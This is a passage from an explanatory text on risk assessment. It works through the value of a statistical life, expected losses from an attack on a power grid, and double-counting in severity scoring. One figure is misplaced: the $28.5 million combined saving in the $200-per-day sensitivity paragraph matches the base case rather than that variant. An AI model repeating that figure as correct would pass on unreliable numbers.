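The official values of a statistical life are based on what people would pay to avoid small risks, so an assessor can't infer from them what a society would give to avoid losing a million people at once. The values also rise with income. If an assessor used a separate value for each country, a death in a poor country would count as a much smaller loss than one in a rich country, which many people would reject. Using one value everywhere avoids this problem, provided the assessor reports the value and tries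 at least one other.

### An attack on a power grid

Converting harm to money works well when the harm has a natural unit and the list of outcomes is short. Suppose an attack on a power grid is expected once every 50 years, operators contain 90% of attacks, and each day without power costs $100 per person.

| Outcome | Chance, given an attack | People without power | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
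| Contained | 90% | 5 million | 3 | $1.5 billion |
| Not contained | 10% | 20 million | 10 | $20 billion |

The expected loss per attack is (0.9 × $1.5 billion) + (0.1 × $20 billion) = $3.35 billion. Multiplying this by 0.02 gives an expected annual loss of $67 million. Uncontained attacks are a tenth of the total but cause about 60% of the expected loss.

The operators are considering two improvements. Spare transformers would shorten the longer outage from ten days to five, reducing the cost of the outage from $20 billion to $10 billion. Better barriers between parts of the grid would raise the chance of containment from 90% to 95%.

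| | Expected loss per attack | Expected loss per year | Losses above $5 billion | Losses above $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.35 billion | $67 million | Once in 500 years | Once in 500 years |
| Shorter outage | $2.35 billion | $47 million | Once in 500 years | Never |
| Better containment | $2.43 billion | $48.5 million | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Both | $1.93 billion | $38.5 million | Once in 1,000 years | Never |

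The shorter outage cuts the expected loss by 30%, and better containment cuts it by 28%. Better containment saves slightly less because a contained attack still costs $1.5 billion. If the two improvements cost the same, expected loss gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

The last two columns show how the options differ. An operator who would go bankrupt after losing $15 billion should buy the spare transformers, because in this model they eliminate losses of that size, while better containment only halves their frequency. An operator who would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion should choose containment, because the transformers would not make a loss of that size any rarer. "Never" applies only to the two outcomes in the model, and a real attack could also damage the spare transformers.

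Neither severity scale works well for the example. A $20 billion loss falls in the gap between the Delphi study's bands. On the British scale, $20 billion is catastrophic and $10 billion, or about £7.5 billion, is significant, so the transformers would lower the impact score by a whole level. Better containment would lower only the likelihood of the uncontained attack and leave its impact score at 5, even though the two improvements are worth nearly the same.

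The cost of a day without power is also an assumption. If each day after the third cost $200 per person because reserves had run out, the longer outage would cost $34 billion. Shortening it would then cut the expected loss by 42%, compared with 34% for better containment. Making both improvements would save $28.5 million a year, less than the $38.5 million sum of their separate savings, because better containment leaves fewer long outages to shorten.

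### Counting duration and containment twice

The $67 million figure already accounts for duration, through the 3 and 10 days, and for containment, through the 90% and 10% and the difference between 5 million and 20 million people. An assessor who also scores these dimensions separately and adds the scores to the total counts them twice.

Suppose the assessor multiplies the expected loss by the average outage length, 3.7 days, and then by the chance that containment fails. The table shows how much each improvement appears to reduce the result.

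| What the assessor calculates | Shorter outage | Better containment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 30% | 28% |
| Expected loss × average outage | 39% | 34% |
| Expected loss × average outage × chance that containment fails | 39% | 67% |

On the last line, better containment looks far more valuable than a shorter outage, even though nothing about the grid or the attack has changed. Adding separate scores or taking their weighted average distorts the result in the same way, but the distortion is harder to notice because the scores have no units.

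The British register could count duration twice if the government added it as an eighth dimension, since assessors already consider duration when they score the other seven. The Delphi scale could likewise count the same blackout damage as infrastructure, property and financial loss, but its instruction to use only the highest level prevents this.

Listing duration and containment next to the total is harmless as long as nobody adds them to it. The operators need to know that the longer outage lasts ten days and that one attack in ten escapes containment, because those are the numbers they can change.

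Deaths can be added as a separate cost if the $100 covers only lost business and spoiled goods. Suppose the longer outage also kills 300 people. At $13 million each, their deaths would add $3.9 billion to its cost and $7.8 million to the expected loss per year. But if the $100 came from asking people what they would pay to avoid a day without power, some of their answers may already include the risk of death, for example to a relative on a ventilator. Adding the full $3.9 billion would then count some of the harm from deaths twice. The assessor has to find out what the $100 includes before adding anything to it.
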